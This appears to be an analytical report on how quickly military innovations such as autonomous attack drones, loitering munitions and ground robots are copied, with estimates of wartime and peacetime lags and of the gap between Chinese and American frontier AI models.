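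The best-documented strike came on 6 July 2026, when a Molniya killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Investigators found that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. They could also read the computer's contents, including the kinds of target its software was trained to recognise. They believe that a person chose the petrol station in advance and that the drone then selected its own target within the station, such as propane tanks. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, not in the one that killed the three people.

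The opinion article *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) describes the July strike as the first of its kind. The V2U reports are more than a year older, so "first" is defensible only if it means the first well-documented deaths.

On 2 December 2026, jet-powered drones attacked Kyiv in daylight and killed nine people (Shandra, 2026, *Russia "terrorizes Kyiv" with attack drones in broad daylight, killing nine*). Of the 77 drones launched at Ukraine the night before, 52 were also jet-powered (Rannou, 2026, *Russian attacks kill 10, injure 107, across Ukraine over past day*). *Ukraine Drone Brief* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) reports that the drones that struck Kyiv used an autonomous guidance system. Attack drones do better at night, but analysts cited in the brief think Russia flew by day to test and calibrate camera-based guidance. One of them, Ivan Luzghin, counted roughly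 60 to 65 jet-powered drones sent against Kyiv in daylight over 48 hours.

That explanation is plausible but unproven. A human pilot watching live video also needs daylight, and Moroziuk reported in October that Russian pilots were steering jet-powered drones over Kyiv by mesh radio. Some Russian designs can find and select targets without an operator, but no public evidence shows that any drone did so on 2 December. To settle the question, investigators would have to publish an examination of the wreckage, as they did after Zaporizhzhia.

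Ukraine's lag behind the V2U is harder to determine, but it is somewhere between zero, if its 2025 claims are accurate, and 15 months. Fedorov said in May 2025 that a new Ukrainian "mother drone" could find and strike targets autonomously with two smaller drones, though ISW thought its actual autonomy was unclear. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had full authority to select and kill without human oversight. Drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy made the claim, which Kyiv has not confirmed. Ukraine's official position is that it does not field such weapons. Fedorov, by then a former defence minister, has said that Ukraine is testing AI systems that select their own targets in Crimea.

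Even an exact figure for the lag might not measure technical skill. The last step to full autonomy may be only a change of settings, as with loitering munitions, so a government that holds back could look years behind when it is not. The Molfar study argues that a side firing enough cheap drones could tolerate a 25 per cent error rate.

### Countering and the Geran

The Geran is the clearest documented example of a weapon changing in response to an enemy's defences. According to a September 2026 CSIS study of the Geran, the feedback loop between operators and engineers takes weeks. One Geran that Ukraine shot down on 15 October 2025 contained a satellite receiver installed on 8 October, so it took at most a week to get from the factory to Ukraine.

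That example shows how fast finished drones reached the front. Changes to the design took longer:

- **Resistance to jamming.** The Geran's satellite antenna had four elements in 2023, and more elements let it ignore more jammers. A circular eight-element version was in use by January 2025 and one with 16 elements by March, and another 16-element design followed in about three months.
- **Contact with operators.** In November 2023 someone taped a mobile phone modem to the tail of a Geran. A standard version appeared in early 2025, almost every Geran had one by that June, and by the end of the year it was inside the body.
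- **Speed.** Russia first used an Iranian jet-powered model in January 2024. It was setting up its own production about a year later, and it introduced redesigned airframes in 2026.

Russia could therefore put an experiment into combat in weeks, but took about 14 months to make the modem standard and more than two years to get from the first jet to a mass-produced one. It also abandoned some ideas, such as a Starlink terminal that turned up on one Geran in September 2024. CSIS worked largely from wreckage and Ukrainian intelligence, so each change may have started somewhat earlier than its recorded date.

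Ukraine's defences also improved in bursts. Its monthly interception rate for Gerans rose from 77 per cent in February 2024 to 97 per cent in May. An apparent Russian technical report attributed the rise to a flaw in a new antenna and recommended a circular layout instead. Gerans with a circular antenna were flying by the following January, about eight months after the peak.

Ukraine's interceptor drones had made slow Gerans much less effective by spring 2026, and Russia responded with jet-powered drones. Harasym and colleagues estimate that it launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July. Altman (2026) reports in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* that the new Geran-4 relies on speed and altitude to evade Ukraine's cheap interceptors. The response seems to have taken a few months, but it drew on jet engines that Russia had used in combat since 2024. Harasym and colleagues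 blame Ukraine's leadership for failing to anticipate the jet-powered drones.

Muchitsch reports that Ukraine's interception rate for jet-powered drones recovered from 50–60 per cent in the summer to 66 per cent in October and 77.4 per cent in the week of 22–28 November. Ukraine was stopping 91 per cent of slower drones. On his figures, the share of jet-powered drones getting through fell from 40–50 per cent to 23 per cent, so Ukraine removed about half of their advantage in roughly five months.

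The upward trend over several months is more believable than any single figure in this series. *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026) gives that rate for late September, while *Ukraine intercepts record 82% of Russian jet drones in latest attacks* (NV, 2026) quotes an aviation expert's figure of more than 82 per cent for 7 October alone. The late November figure may partly reflect one good week. The rates also come from Ukraine's own forces, which have an interest in reporting high numbers.

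A better interception rate does not mean that fewer drones hit their targets. The number that gets through is

drones through = launches × (1 − interception rate)

If the summer rate applied in June, between 140 and 175 jet-powered drones got through that month. In the last full week of November, Russia launched 1,126, and 255 got through. Each drone was about half as likely to get through, but more reached Ukraine's cities in that week than in all of June. Russia seems to expect this to continue. President Zelensky has cited Russian documents describing plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027.

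### What keeps the cycle short

Each side can recover the other's weapon from wreckage within days of its first use. Ukrainian forces had the wreckage of a Geran on the first day of its documented use. In Zaporizhzhia the drone's computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts could view its code and stored terrain images. This probably helps more with countering the drone than with copying it, because the defender learns which objects the software looks for.

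Both sides also buy from the same commercial markets. Bondar's team identified 705 AI-related parts from Russian drones. More than half of the parts, and 57 per cent of the processors, came from companies headquartered in the United States. China supplied less than 9 per cent of the parts, though it provides much of the other equipment, such as the Geran's mesh radios and jet engines. Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) reports that the same family of civilian NVIDIA computers appears in several Russian weapons. Ukraine once depended on Chinese parts for nearly all its drones but had cut that share to about 38 per cent by 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

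Software is as easy to get. Bondar writes that Russia isn't trying to compete at the frontier of AI and builds on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as the American Llama and the Chinese Qwen and DeepSeek. Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that Anthropic, an American AI company, identified Russian developers who had used its Claude model to write software for an autonomous swarm of strike drones. A state well behind in general AI has been among the first to use autonomous target selection in combat. The software in these drones is built for narrow tasks and can run on a computer costing a few hundred dollars.

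Other armies find feedback from units the hardest part to reproduce. In Russia, civilian engineers and volunteers try out a design, and the state pays for mass production once it has worked in combat. The Molniya began this way. Private drone schools let operators test new models during training and pass complaints straight to the engineers. Two factories make rival versions of the Geran, so a bad idea at one does not delay the other.

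Both sides also face obstacles that can slow them down. ISW warned in 2025 that by bringing volunteer developers under central control, the Kremlin might take away the independence that had made them useful. Ukraine was short of investment, computing power and AI specialists.

### Do the lessons reach states at peace?

Mick Ryan, a retired Australian general, has written the fullest account of this cycle. Ryan (2025) argues, based on interviews with senior Ukrainian officers, that Ukraine often innovates first and that Russia has become a "fast follower". The table above only partly supports this, since Russia moved first in five of the seven cases. But the table covers only aerial drones and their guidance, so it leaves out Ukrainian leads such as Delta.

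*Adaptation War*, which he wrote for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, describes a "knowledge market" in which Russia, China, Iran and North Korea exchange military lessons without a formal alliance, so what one learns can reach the others. He also says that these relationships have limits, which the West should study and exploit.

Some of this exchange is well documented. Iran gave Russia the Shahed, and China sells Russia components. Defense.info's *The Learning Wars* quotes a 2025 American threat assessment that Russia, Iran, China and North Korea are "sharing battlefield lessons", and notes that North Korean troops have gained combat experience alongside Russians. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) also treats the network as already operating.

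But Russia is at war, North Korea sent troops to fight, and Iran has been at war with the United States. China is the only one of the four at peace, so it is the only test of whether lessons reach a state that isn't fighting. The public evidence on China is thin. It mainly documents parts going from China to Russia, and the clearest sign of a lesson going the other way is the doubtful case of China's Shahed-like drone. China may well have learned a great deal from the war, but that is a reasonable guess about secret matters, and we can't measure a lag from it.

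Kempkey and colleagues also look at drug cartels, whose drone attacks in Mexico rose from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Reports that cartel members had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones came later, so they can't explain that rise. The researchers judge that human skill has so far spread, but not AI knowledge.

The record of Western armies is easier to check. Ryan's *Fast Following* (2026) says that lessons now travel in weeks but that Western militaries are still slow to copy what works. His Lowy Institute paper, *Modern war and the systemic learning deficit in Western military institutions*, finds that after four years of watching Ukraine they have not built the main lessons into doctrine, force structure or procurement. They have collected those lessons, though. *Innovation and Adaptation Lessons from the Russia-Ukraine War*,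 from the US Army War College, is part of a study that the Army ordered after the 2022 invasion.

A country can learn about a new foreign weapon within weeks but take years to copy it, as the United States did with the Shahed drone.

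## Why are some weapons copied faster than others?

Russia was using the Shahed-136 against Ukraine 14 months after the drone's first known strike. The United States took 55 months to use a copy, despite having far better engineers and a captured example. Two theories from political science could help explain such gaps. One emphasises what a weapon costs and how much an army must reorganise to use it, and the other emphasises how hard modern weapons are to make. The cases so far suggest that speed also depends on whether somebody is willing to sell the weapon or its parts, and whether the follower is at war or has seen the weapon succeed.

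### Cost and reorganisation

Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist and former Pentagon official, set out adoption-capacity theory in a 2010 book, *The Diffusion of Military Power*. In this theory, the spread of a military innovation depends on two requirements. The first is financial intensity, the amount of money a state needs to adopt the innovation, which rises with the unit cost of the hardware and is higher when the underlying technology has no commercial uses. The second is organisational capital, a force's capacity for change. In a 2018 article on AI, Horowitz explains that an innovation requires a lot of organisational capital when it disrupts what a force sees as its main task or threatens the standing of its elite, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

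High costs favour countries that are already rich and powerful. But Horowitz argues in *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, that the need for sweeping changes in recruitment, training and doctrine can handicap the richest states and help smaller, more nimble ones.

Horowitz tested the theory on battle fleets, aircraft carriers, nuclear weapons and suicide bombing. Carriers are the clearest example of both requirements being high. Britain invented the carrier, but its navy was so committed to battleships that it at first used carrier aircraft mainly to spot for the battleships' guns. The United States and Japan had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could strike by itself. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers and failed. By 2018, China had been trying for two decades and was only beginning to do it well. Most other navies did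 not try. *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, notes Horowitz's finding that they much preferred to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. A lead can therefore lose its value even if nobody copies the weapon.

Nuclear weapons were very expensive but needed little reorganisation. As more scientists gained nuclear experience, the cost of a programme fell and more states could attempt one.

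Adoption-capacity theory fits the American delay in copying the Shahed well. The drone was cheap, but the Pentagon was a rich, established institution with expensive missiles and aircraft that already did the job. The theory also fits Russia's speed, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates does roughly what a cruise missile does, and using it takes few new habits.

The Harpy doesn't fit Horowitz's theory well. China paid only about $550,000 to $700,000 for each one, and a small specialised unit could operate them. The theory implies that such a weapon should spread quickly, yet 23 years passed between the Harpy's entry into service and the tenth country's first loitering munition. Ground robots were also fairly cheap, but hardly any army wanted them in large numbers before 2024. Horowitz replies that his theory covers major changes in how forces fight, not individual devices. That answers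 the objection, but a forecaster doesn't yet know whether a new weapon will turn out to be a major change.

Organisational capital is also hard to measure. Horowitz used a terrorist group's age to judge its flexibility, reasoning that older groups are more rigid. In an exchange published by the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued that size was a better measure. The same difficulty applies to armies. Unless scholars agree on a measure beforehand, they can call a force flexible just because it adopted a weapon, or rigid because it didn't.

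### Complexity

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that weapons have become so complex that a follower can no longer catch up cheaply by using the leader's research and avoiding its mistakes. This was possible around 1900, they say, and scholars of international relations often assume it still is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million.

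Complex weapons are slower to copy for two reasons. First, they require more absorptive capacity, which is the laboratories, test sites, skilled workers and experience a country needs to use foreign blueprints. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to make them. Second, more of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by experience and cannot fully write it down. Even the original maker can lose this knowledge. The US Navy needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce a material for its own nuclear warheads, because almost everyone who had made it in the 1980s had left.

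The Gillis test the argument on two rising powers. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with the firepower of two or three older ones, which made every existing battle fleet obsolete. Germany was badly placed to respond because it had little more than a decade of experience in building modern warships, and Admiral Tirpitz, the head of its navy, had obstructed research on turbines because costlier ships might lose him political support. Germany still matched the new type within three to five years, largely by drawing on civilian industry. The steelmaker Krupp supplied six-inch armour about as effective as British eight-inch plate, and the chemical industry provided better propellant for the guns. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets hit their targets at similar rates, with 2.45 per cent of British shells and 2.3 per cent of German ones.

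China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s to match the American F-22. It had help that Germany never had. Chinese hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including stealth fighter designs, and China obtained the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft that came down in Serbia in 1999. Russian engineers trained Chinese workers, and China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015. Its J-20 entered service in 2017. In early 2019, the Gillis judged it still inferior to the F-22 because its sides and rear were easier to detect and its engines could not sustain supersonic flight efficiently. Their article in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), named engines and aerospace software as the other main areas where Chinese industry lagged.

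Espionage seems to have saved China little time on the J-20, which took about twenty years to develop, as long as the F-22 took the Americans. Espionage may have saved some money. The Gillis cite estimates of $100–120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22. They put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, though those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent.

But China's diffusion lag, measured by date of first service, was about the same for stealth fighters as for armed MALE drones, which are much simpler aircraft. The F-22 became operational in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, a lag of 12 years. The lag for the drones was 10 to 14 years. This suggests that complexity affects the quality of a copy more than how soon the first one appears.

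Two cases are also a weak basis for a theory about a century of weapons. Germany was already a leading industrial power in an open naval race, while China started with Soviet aircraft designs from the 1950s. The Gillis reply that China had the advantage in economic growth, military spending and access to foreign technology, which makes its slowness stronger evidence for their theory. This is reasonable, but it can't separate the effect of the F-22's complexity from that of China's weak aircraft industry in the 1990s. Their evidence also ends in early 2019, so it doesn't show how much the J-20 has improved since.

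### Did drones escape the limits?

The Gillis had applied similar reasoning to drones in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), which concluded that fears about the spread of drone warfare were "significantly exaggerated" because good drones were difficult to make and to learn to use. They compared counting a country's drones to counting its trains in the early twentieth century while ignoring how much railway track it had. They argued that drone warfare needed satellites, command centres, trained crews and doctrine, and that only the richest and most advanced states would be able to field drones that could change the global balance of power.

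They made more specific claims that May, in The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016), and ten years of evidence now bears on them:

- **Makers.** The Gillis pointed out that Turkey had not managed to build its own Predator. Turkey had received its first armed Bayraktar TB2s two months earlier and used them in combat that September. France was a better example. It had spent about 15 years on failed drone programmes before deciding in 2013 to buy Reapers.
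- **Strikes abroad.** They wrote that only the United States, Britain and Russia had used drones to strike outside their own borders, which left out Israel. By early 2024, 12 states had done so.
- **Vulnerability.** They expected slow drones to fail against even basic air defences. Russian forces did largely drive the TB2 from the sky within months in 2022.
- **Skill.** They noted that Iraq's first drone strike had hit Iraqi soldiers by mistake. Contractors and suppliers still seem to fly drones for several owners.

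The Gillis were right that owning drones differs from being able to wage drone warfare, but they underestimated how many states could gain from them. Azerbaijan is not among the richest or most advanced countries, yet drones helped it win a war in 2020. In fairness to the Gillis' article, that regional war did not alter the global balance of power. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) later described drones as part of an old contest between aircraft that hide and defences that find them.

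Cheap drones pose a bigger problem for the Gillis' argument. In *The New Era of Drone Warfare Takes Root in Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) use the term "precise mass" for the large-scale use of cheap, accurate and increasingly autonomous weapons. These weapons do not have to be as reliable as fighter jets. The Gillis observed in their 2019 *Diplomat* article that a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter, but an army launching a hundred one-way drones a night can lose several to engine trouble with little effect. The drones are also simpler to build. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, while SpektreWorks, which makes the American copy of the Shahed, may have had as few as 15 employees.

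A follower can quickly carry out a first strike with cheap drones, but the industrial and organisational limits return when it wants enough drones and pilots to strike every day. Ukraine launches about 9,000 drones a day and trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025. Soldiers there say a new pilot of a first-person-view drone needs about three months to become minimally effective.

Horowitz and the Gillis disagree most clearly about software. Gilli and Gilli expect autonomy to make weapons more complex and therefore harder to copy, while Horowitz expects that an algorithm can spread easily once somebody has created it. The war in Ukraine suggests that each is right about a different kind of software. Automatic lock-on, which a factory can add to a drone as a separate module, spread quickly from one army to the other, though making it reliable took far longer, the kind of integration problem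 the Gillis describe. Russia has found it much harder to match Ukraine's Delta system, which depends on reports from thousands of people.

### Suppliers and common parts

A state that can buy a weapon avoids most of the difficulties of making it. Armed drones spread faster after China began exporting them, and faster still after Turkey did. Regressions on which states acquired drones also point to China's entry into the market as a factor. Supply explains little about the states that built their own. China, Iran and Russia took between 10 and 19 years, and for most of that time they had no outside source of finished armed drones.

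Buying a weapon also doesn't teach the buyer to make it. China made Russia's Su-27 fighter under licence, broke the agreement in 2004 and produced its own version. At one point, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every 30 flying hours, compared with 400 for the Su-27. In 2016 China bought 24 Su-35s, an improved Russian model of the Su-27. Japan was a leader in high technology and had cooperated with America on weapons for decades, but the fighter it built from the F-16 was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

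Tacit knowledge helps explain why Russia agreed to pay Iran several times what the Shahed cost to make. The deal included help in setting up a factory, and the Gillis stress that people pass on tacit knowledge best face to face.

Widely available parts can help a weapon spread even when no one sells the finished weapon. Horowitz gives the example of railways, which gave armies a new way to move and concentrate troops in the nineteenth century. Merchants wanted fast freight, so dense networks spread around the world and no country could keep a lasting advantage in them. Commercial demand for cameras, batteries and small computers now helps drones spread in the same way. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, reports that one Ukrainian company sells AI guidance modules for $300 per drone.

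But many of these parts come from China, so a state that refuses to depend on China loses much of the benefit. American rules limit Chinese components in weapons, and one manufacturer told Steckler that building drones in the United States is "literally 100 times more expensive". A Ukrainian company working with a British partner beat every American entrant in the first phase of a Pentagon competition for cheap drones.

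### War and visible success

Ground robots and loitering munitions show the effect of demand most clearly. Armies had known about remotely driven vehicles for decades, but Russia and Ukraine adopted them in large numbers only when the war created a pressing need. Interest in loitering munitions surged after Azerbaijan's victory in 2020.

Demand was only part of the reason, because small computers and cameras also became much cheaper over the same years. A Ukrainian brigade in 1995 could not have bought a cheap robot with a live video link, however much it wanted one.

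Militaries can be slow to adopt weapons even in wartime. Steckler recalls that American troops in Iraq urgently asked for vehicles that could survive roadside bombs, and that years of delay led to hundreds of deaths. In Ukraine, senior leaders at first resisted both first-person-view and fibre-optic drones, which they thought looked too crude. A complex weapon can take a long time to field even when the buyer is desperate and the seller has agreed. Washington approved the transfer of F-16s to Ukraine in May 2023, the first jets arrived in August 2024, and the Ukrainian air force needed several more months before it could fly them consistently.

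Countries have less incentive to copy a weapon used in someone else's war than one used in their own. Russia began using Shaheds in September 2022, and the first American strike with a copy came 41 months later. The United States did little copying for the first year or more. Oman Observer's *The cheap drones shaping the war with Iran* dates the American reverse-engineering to 2024.

### Owning a weapon and using it

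Steckler, a former Army aviation officer, uses autonomous drones to examine why the American military is slow to adopt AI. He groups the obstacles into eight categories: technical problems, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight of the use of force. Most of them arise after a working system exists, so they lengthen the adoption lag rather than the copying lag.

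Steckler's best example comes from his own branch. In Iraq in 2006, an Army task force paired Apache attack helicopters with drones and raised the success rate of missions from 80 to as much as 95 per cent, according to the brigade's commander. The United States had the technology and evidence that it worked. When the Army adopted the idea more widely in 2014, it picked the Shadow, an ageing surveillance drone, and treated it as an assistant to the helicopter. The Shadow was slow to launch and could not fly in weather that an Apache could handle, so units began deploying without it. In 2024, months after announcing the programme's end, the Army was still praising the pairing, and it kept the programme until 2025. Steckler blames a culture that rewards persistence and the lack of any channel for junior leaders to report that the idea wasn't working.

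Bureaucracy mattered more in the Replicator Initiative, a Pentagon programme launched in 2023 to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. By its deadline in August 2025, it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it had no budget line and had to use the services' existing contracts. They also said that one office managed the Switchblade's aircraft and another managed its munition.

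Software that helps people with their existing work meets less resistance. Project Maven, a Pentagon system that uses AI to find targets in images and other data, began in 2017. In 2018 Horowitz correctly predicted that it would be relatively easy to adopt, because analysing drone footage faster threatened nobody's status. An official said the system went from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and then to 5,000 once it included Anthropic's Claude model. By contrast, the Navy declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on carriers by itself, a decision Horowitz sees as bureaucratic resistance to a disruptive technology.

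Steckler expects a total war with a rival such as China to remove some of these barriers quickly. He thinks political objections would fall first and bureaucratic ones soon after, and military culture would change once the harm from clinging to old methods became clear. Ukraine cut its time for testing and approving uncrewed systems from one or two years to as little as two weeks. But he doubts that a war could quickly supply the batteries, rare earths and basic chips that America gets from China, or train a large force to fight in a new way. He thinks a limited war would leave most of the barriers in place. His forecast relies mainly on analogies with Ukraine and the Second World War, and Ukraine's military bureaucracy was much smaller and less settled than America's.

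China's adoption lag is harder to judge. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) compares how different procurement systems turn military AI into fighting power, using Chinese-language doctrine and strike data for Russia's Lancet munition. Ruzic argues that the American gap is institutional, not technological, and that scarcity pushes America's adversaries towards more lethal choices. The argument is stronger for Russia than for China, because strike data show what a weapon did in war, while doctrine shows only what an army plans to do. Chinese industry can clearly produce drones faster than anyone, but production shouldn't be equated with competence, since China has long struggled with carriers and rushed the J-20 into service with known gaps.

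### Scoring the cases

The table gives scores for each class of weapon in an early and a recent period. A score of 2 means the factor favoured fast copying, and 0 means it was an obstacle. "Ease of use" combines low cost with little need for reorganisation.

| Weapon and period | Ease of use | Ease of making | Supply | Demand | Lowest hurdle score | Observed lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed MALE drones, 2001–2013 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10–14 years (China), about 13 (Iran) |
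| Armed MALE drones, since 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | About a year from order to delivery |
| Loitering munitions: Harpy, from 1991 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Up to 8 years (China, by purchase), 28 (Iran) |
| Loitering munitions: Shahed-136 to Russia | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 months |
| Ground vehicles, 2007–2023 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7–13 years |
| Ground vehicles, since 2024 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0–18 months |
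| Guidance software: image matching, from the 1980s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | About 40 years to reach cheap drones |
| Guidance software: automatic lock-on, since 2023 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4–9 months |

Adding up the scores would be misleading. The Harpy would get 4 out of 8, a middling total, and yet it spread very slowly because most states had no use for it. A good score on one factor rarely makes up for a 0 on another. The exception is that a state can either make a weapon or buy it, so only the better of those two scores matters. The sixth column therefore follows the rule

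lowest hurdle score = min(ease of use, max(ease of making, supply), demand)

Every row with a 0 has a lag of about seven years or more, and every row with a 1 or 2 has a lag of 18 months or less. Anyone scoring these cases already knows how they turned out, so the fit does not test the rule. The rule is useful mainly as a checklist for finding the one factor that is holding a rival back. China's purchase of the Harpy shows why each country should be scored separately. Few states wanted a weapon for attacking radars, but China did and had it within eight years.

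### What to expect from a new autonomous weapon

Ten cases of major rivals copying a weapon give a rough base rate for peacetime. The lags were 4 years (Germany and the dreadnought), 5 (the United States and the Shahed-136), 7 (Russia and ground robots), 8 (China and the Harpy), 12 (China and the stealth fighter), 12 (China and armed drones), 13 (Iran and armed drones), 13 (China and armed ground robots), 19 (Russia and armed drones) and 28 (Iran and the Harpy). The median is 12 years, and the middle six run from 7 to 13. The list includes only rivals that eventually got the weapon, so it overstates how fast rivals copy. But half of these weapons date from before small computers and cameras were cheap, and a new weapon would probably spread faster.

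The two followers with the shortest lags had clear evidence of a weapon they needed to match. For a capable rival at peace that has watched the weapon succeed, a reasonable range is two to five years. The lower end comes from the United States, which reverse-engineered the Shahed in 2024 and used its copy in combat in February 2026.

Nearly all the wartime evidence comes from Russia and Ukraine, where the lag between one side's first use of a weapon and the other's runs from about 3 to 18 months. The lags for automatic lock-on and for drones that select their own targets fall within that range, though the dates for target selection are unreliable.

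| Situation of the rival | First use | Use at scale |
|---|---|---|
| At peace, no proof that the weapon works in war | 7–13 years, with some cases beyond 20 | Often a decade or more later, if at all |
| At peace, after a visible success | 2–5 years | Several more years |
| At war, cheap weapon using commercial parts | 3–18 months | 1–3 years after the leader's first use |
| At war, weapon as complex as a stealth fighter | No modern case | No modern case |

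The figures for use at scale in peacetime are the least certain because they rest on a few examples, such as the 11 years between the unveiling of Poland's Warmate and its first very large order, and China's two decades with carriers.

A peacetime lag can also end abruptly once a rival goes to war and finds a seller, as Russia did with the Shahed in 2022. A forecaster who predicts that a rival will need seven more years to copy a weapon assumes that the rival will stay at peace and that nobody will sell it the weapon during that time.

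## How large is the lead in frontier AI?

On most measures made in 2026, the best Chinese AI models trailed the best American ones by three to nine months. Much of that spread comes from differences in method. The figures are copying lags, so they exclude the time Chinese companies or armed forces take to put an equal model to use.

### Turning scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a model's result on it is a score, not a date. To express a gap in months, researchers look up when the leader had the score that the follower has now. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. On this scale Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150. If F(s) is the best American score on day s and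 C(t) is the best Chinese score on day t, then

lag(t) = t − (the last day s on which F(s) ≤ C(t))

On 26 January 2026 the best Chinese model on the index was DeepSeek-V3.2, with 146.5 points. American models had passed that level in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, so the lag was more than nine months. The next day the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 points. American models had passed that level with GPT-5, so the lag fell to under six months.

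The lag therefore drops whenever a Chinese company releases a better model, then grows by one day each day until the next such release. A new American model does not change the lag, even though it immediately widens the gap in points. A lag quoted on the day of a Chinese release is the shortest it will be until the next one.

The table applies the formula to six Chinese models that held the national record at release, using Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026.

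| Chinese model | Released | Points behind the best American model | First American model at its level | Lag on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 3 | o1, December 2024 | 1.1 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 December 2025 | 7 | o3, April 2025 | 7.5 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27 January 2026 | 7 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 5.7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | 8 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5.0 months |
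| Qwen3.7-Max | 19 May 2026 | 8 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 5.2 months |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 5 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4.4 months |

From December to May the lag shortened while the gap in points grew slightly. This was possible because American models were improving quickly, so each month of lag represented more ability. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year. A seven-month lag equals about 3.5 points at the old pace and about 8 at the new one.

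### The main estimates

Other groups have used different tests and compared different sets of models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models, reportedly made its own estimate in May 2026. Stanford's annual AI Index gave the lead as a percentage for March. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to data from METR, which measures how long a task an AI model can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), Ahmed warned that the gap may widen.

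| Source | Period | Comparison | Basis | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2023 to December 2025 | Chinese and American models | ECI; scores within one point count as equal | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | ECI; scores count as equal unless the closed model is clearly better | 4 months on average |
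| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Chinese and American models | Difference in score | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | May 2026 | Chinese and American models | Own evaluation | About 8 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Chinese and American models | Forecast | Up to 9 months |
| Raschka | 3 December 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | About 3 months |

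Comparing open-weight with closed models is now nearly the same as comparing China with the United States, because almost all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the frontier American ones are closed. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline in which every key open-weight release of 2023 came from the American company Meta or the French company Mistral. In the same timeline, all but one of the key releases from January 2025 to August 2026 came from China. This shift helps explain why the average lag since 2023 is three months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese ones. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release, the longest gap Epoch AI found.

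Raschka's estimate is the newest. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after an American model first reached the same score. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. At launch, earlier releases on Raschka's list trailed by between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1 405B) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1).

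Converting the Stanford figure into months requires knowing how fast the underlying score rises. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. In early March 2026 the best American model on Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.4 Pro, scored about 7 per cent higher than Kimi K2.5. If Epoch AI added 100 points to every model's score, the same gap in points would be about 4 per cent.

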